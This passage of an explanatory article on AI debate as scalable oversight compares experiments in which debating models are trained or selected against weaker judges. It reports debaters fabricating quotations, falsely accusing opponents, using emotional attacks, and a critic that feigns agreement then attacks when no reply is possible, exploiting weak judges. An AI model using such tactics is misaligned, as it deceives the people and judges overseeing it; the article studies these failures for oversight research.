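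The transcripts show why a weaker judge needed the reply. In the two-turn format, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could respond, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. But Alice also began to write in bold and capitals and to make accusations against Bob.

### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

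Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved answers to mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B.

The critic in that experiment learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a four-turn version, it first agreed that the solution looked correct and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge developed the same problem more slowly.

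The proposer's accuracy still rose. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, explains that a judge's signal only has to be informative on average for the proposer to improve. If the judge gives correct solutions a 10% chance of winning and wrong ones a 2% chance, most of its verdicts on correct solutions are mistaken, but the proposer still wins more often by being correct. Training fails when the two chances become equal, which seems to have happened to Alice when Bob had no word limit.

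Debate improved the model's answers in both training experiments, but the judge stayed reliable in only one. Kenton and colleagues offer one reason for the difference. In the other experiment, the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think its researchers had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Alice and Bob still had plenty to learn about mathematics and finding mistakes, so they could win more often by improving at those as well as by becoming more persuasive.

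The length of the critiques may matter just as much. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words, several times more than Bob's strictest limits allowed. It behaved like Bob in the early runs without a limit. The published Qwen results also come from a single run per format, so chance could explain part of the difference.

### Is it worth training the critic at all?

Arcadia Alignment asked whether the critic has to improve for debate to help. To avoid the expense of full training runs, its researchers used best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If a question has $N$ candidate solutions and the judge ranks them from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), the chance of selecting the solution with rank $k$ is

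$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, this method selects the judge's favourite about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. It also strengthens the critic by favouring the critiques that most reduce the judge's confidence in a solution.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution. The questions covered programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. A smaller Qwen model judged each solution with a single "yes" or "no", and the researchers used the probability it gave to each answer as the score.

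Programming solutions selected using the judge alone won more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of question. A rebuttal round improved accuracy on programming and grid puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs, and strengthening the rebuttals also added little.

One example shows both what a stronger critic can add and how little a judge may check. A program used the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$ to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting from the centre. A weak critique tried several small cases and concluded that each one matched by accident. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique said that two arms of length 1 should take 4 moves on average, while the formula gives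 6, and the judge lowered the chance to zero. The correct average is 5, so the formula was wrong, but the judge apparently missed the error in the critique.

The critique is right that the formula is wrong, but its own calculation is also wrong. The first move always reaches one end, and crossing from there to the other end takes 4 moves on average, so the correct total is 5. The judge reached the right verdict after reading this faulty calculation, but might have been just as persuaded by one against a correct program.

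In a follow-up comment on the results, a researcher distinguished two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which makes the score for each solution less noisy, helped a lot. Picking the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. An overseer may therefore get more from several ordinary critiques than from one highly optimised critic.

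This seems to conflict with early tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which using a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic. Several differences could explain the disagreement.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| How debaters improve | Training changes the model's weights | Selection picks from responses the model already gives |
| Can a trick spread to other questions? | Yes | No |
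| Critic's private reasoning | Unlimited | None |
| Judge in the main experiment | Reasons before voting | Answers with one word |

The second row is probably the most important. A solver that trains for a long time against a fixed critic can learn what that critic misses and exploit it on every problem. Best-of-$n$ selection handles each question separately, so the solver can't learn this, and a fixed critic may look better than it would in real training. Arcadia Alignment also acknowledges that its method can't detect small benefits from a stronger critic, and that such benefits might appear only after the solver starts exploiting the ordinary one.

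The lack of private reasoning may have held back the stronger critics too. Without it, a critic has to look for errors in front of the judge, and often raises several false alarms before finding a real error. By then, the judge may no longer trust the critic. Limiting the judge to one-word answers seems to have mattered less, because letting it reason first on the programming questions barely changed the results once a critic was involved.
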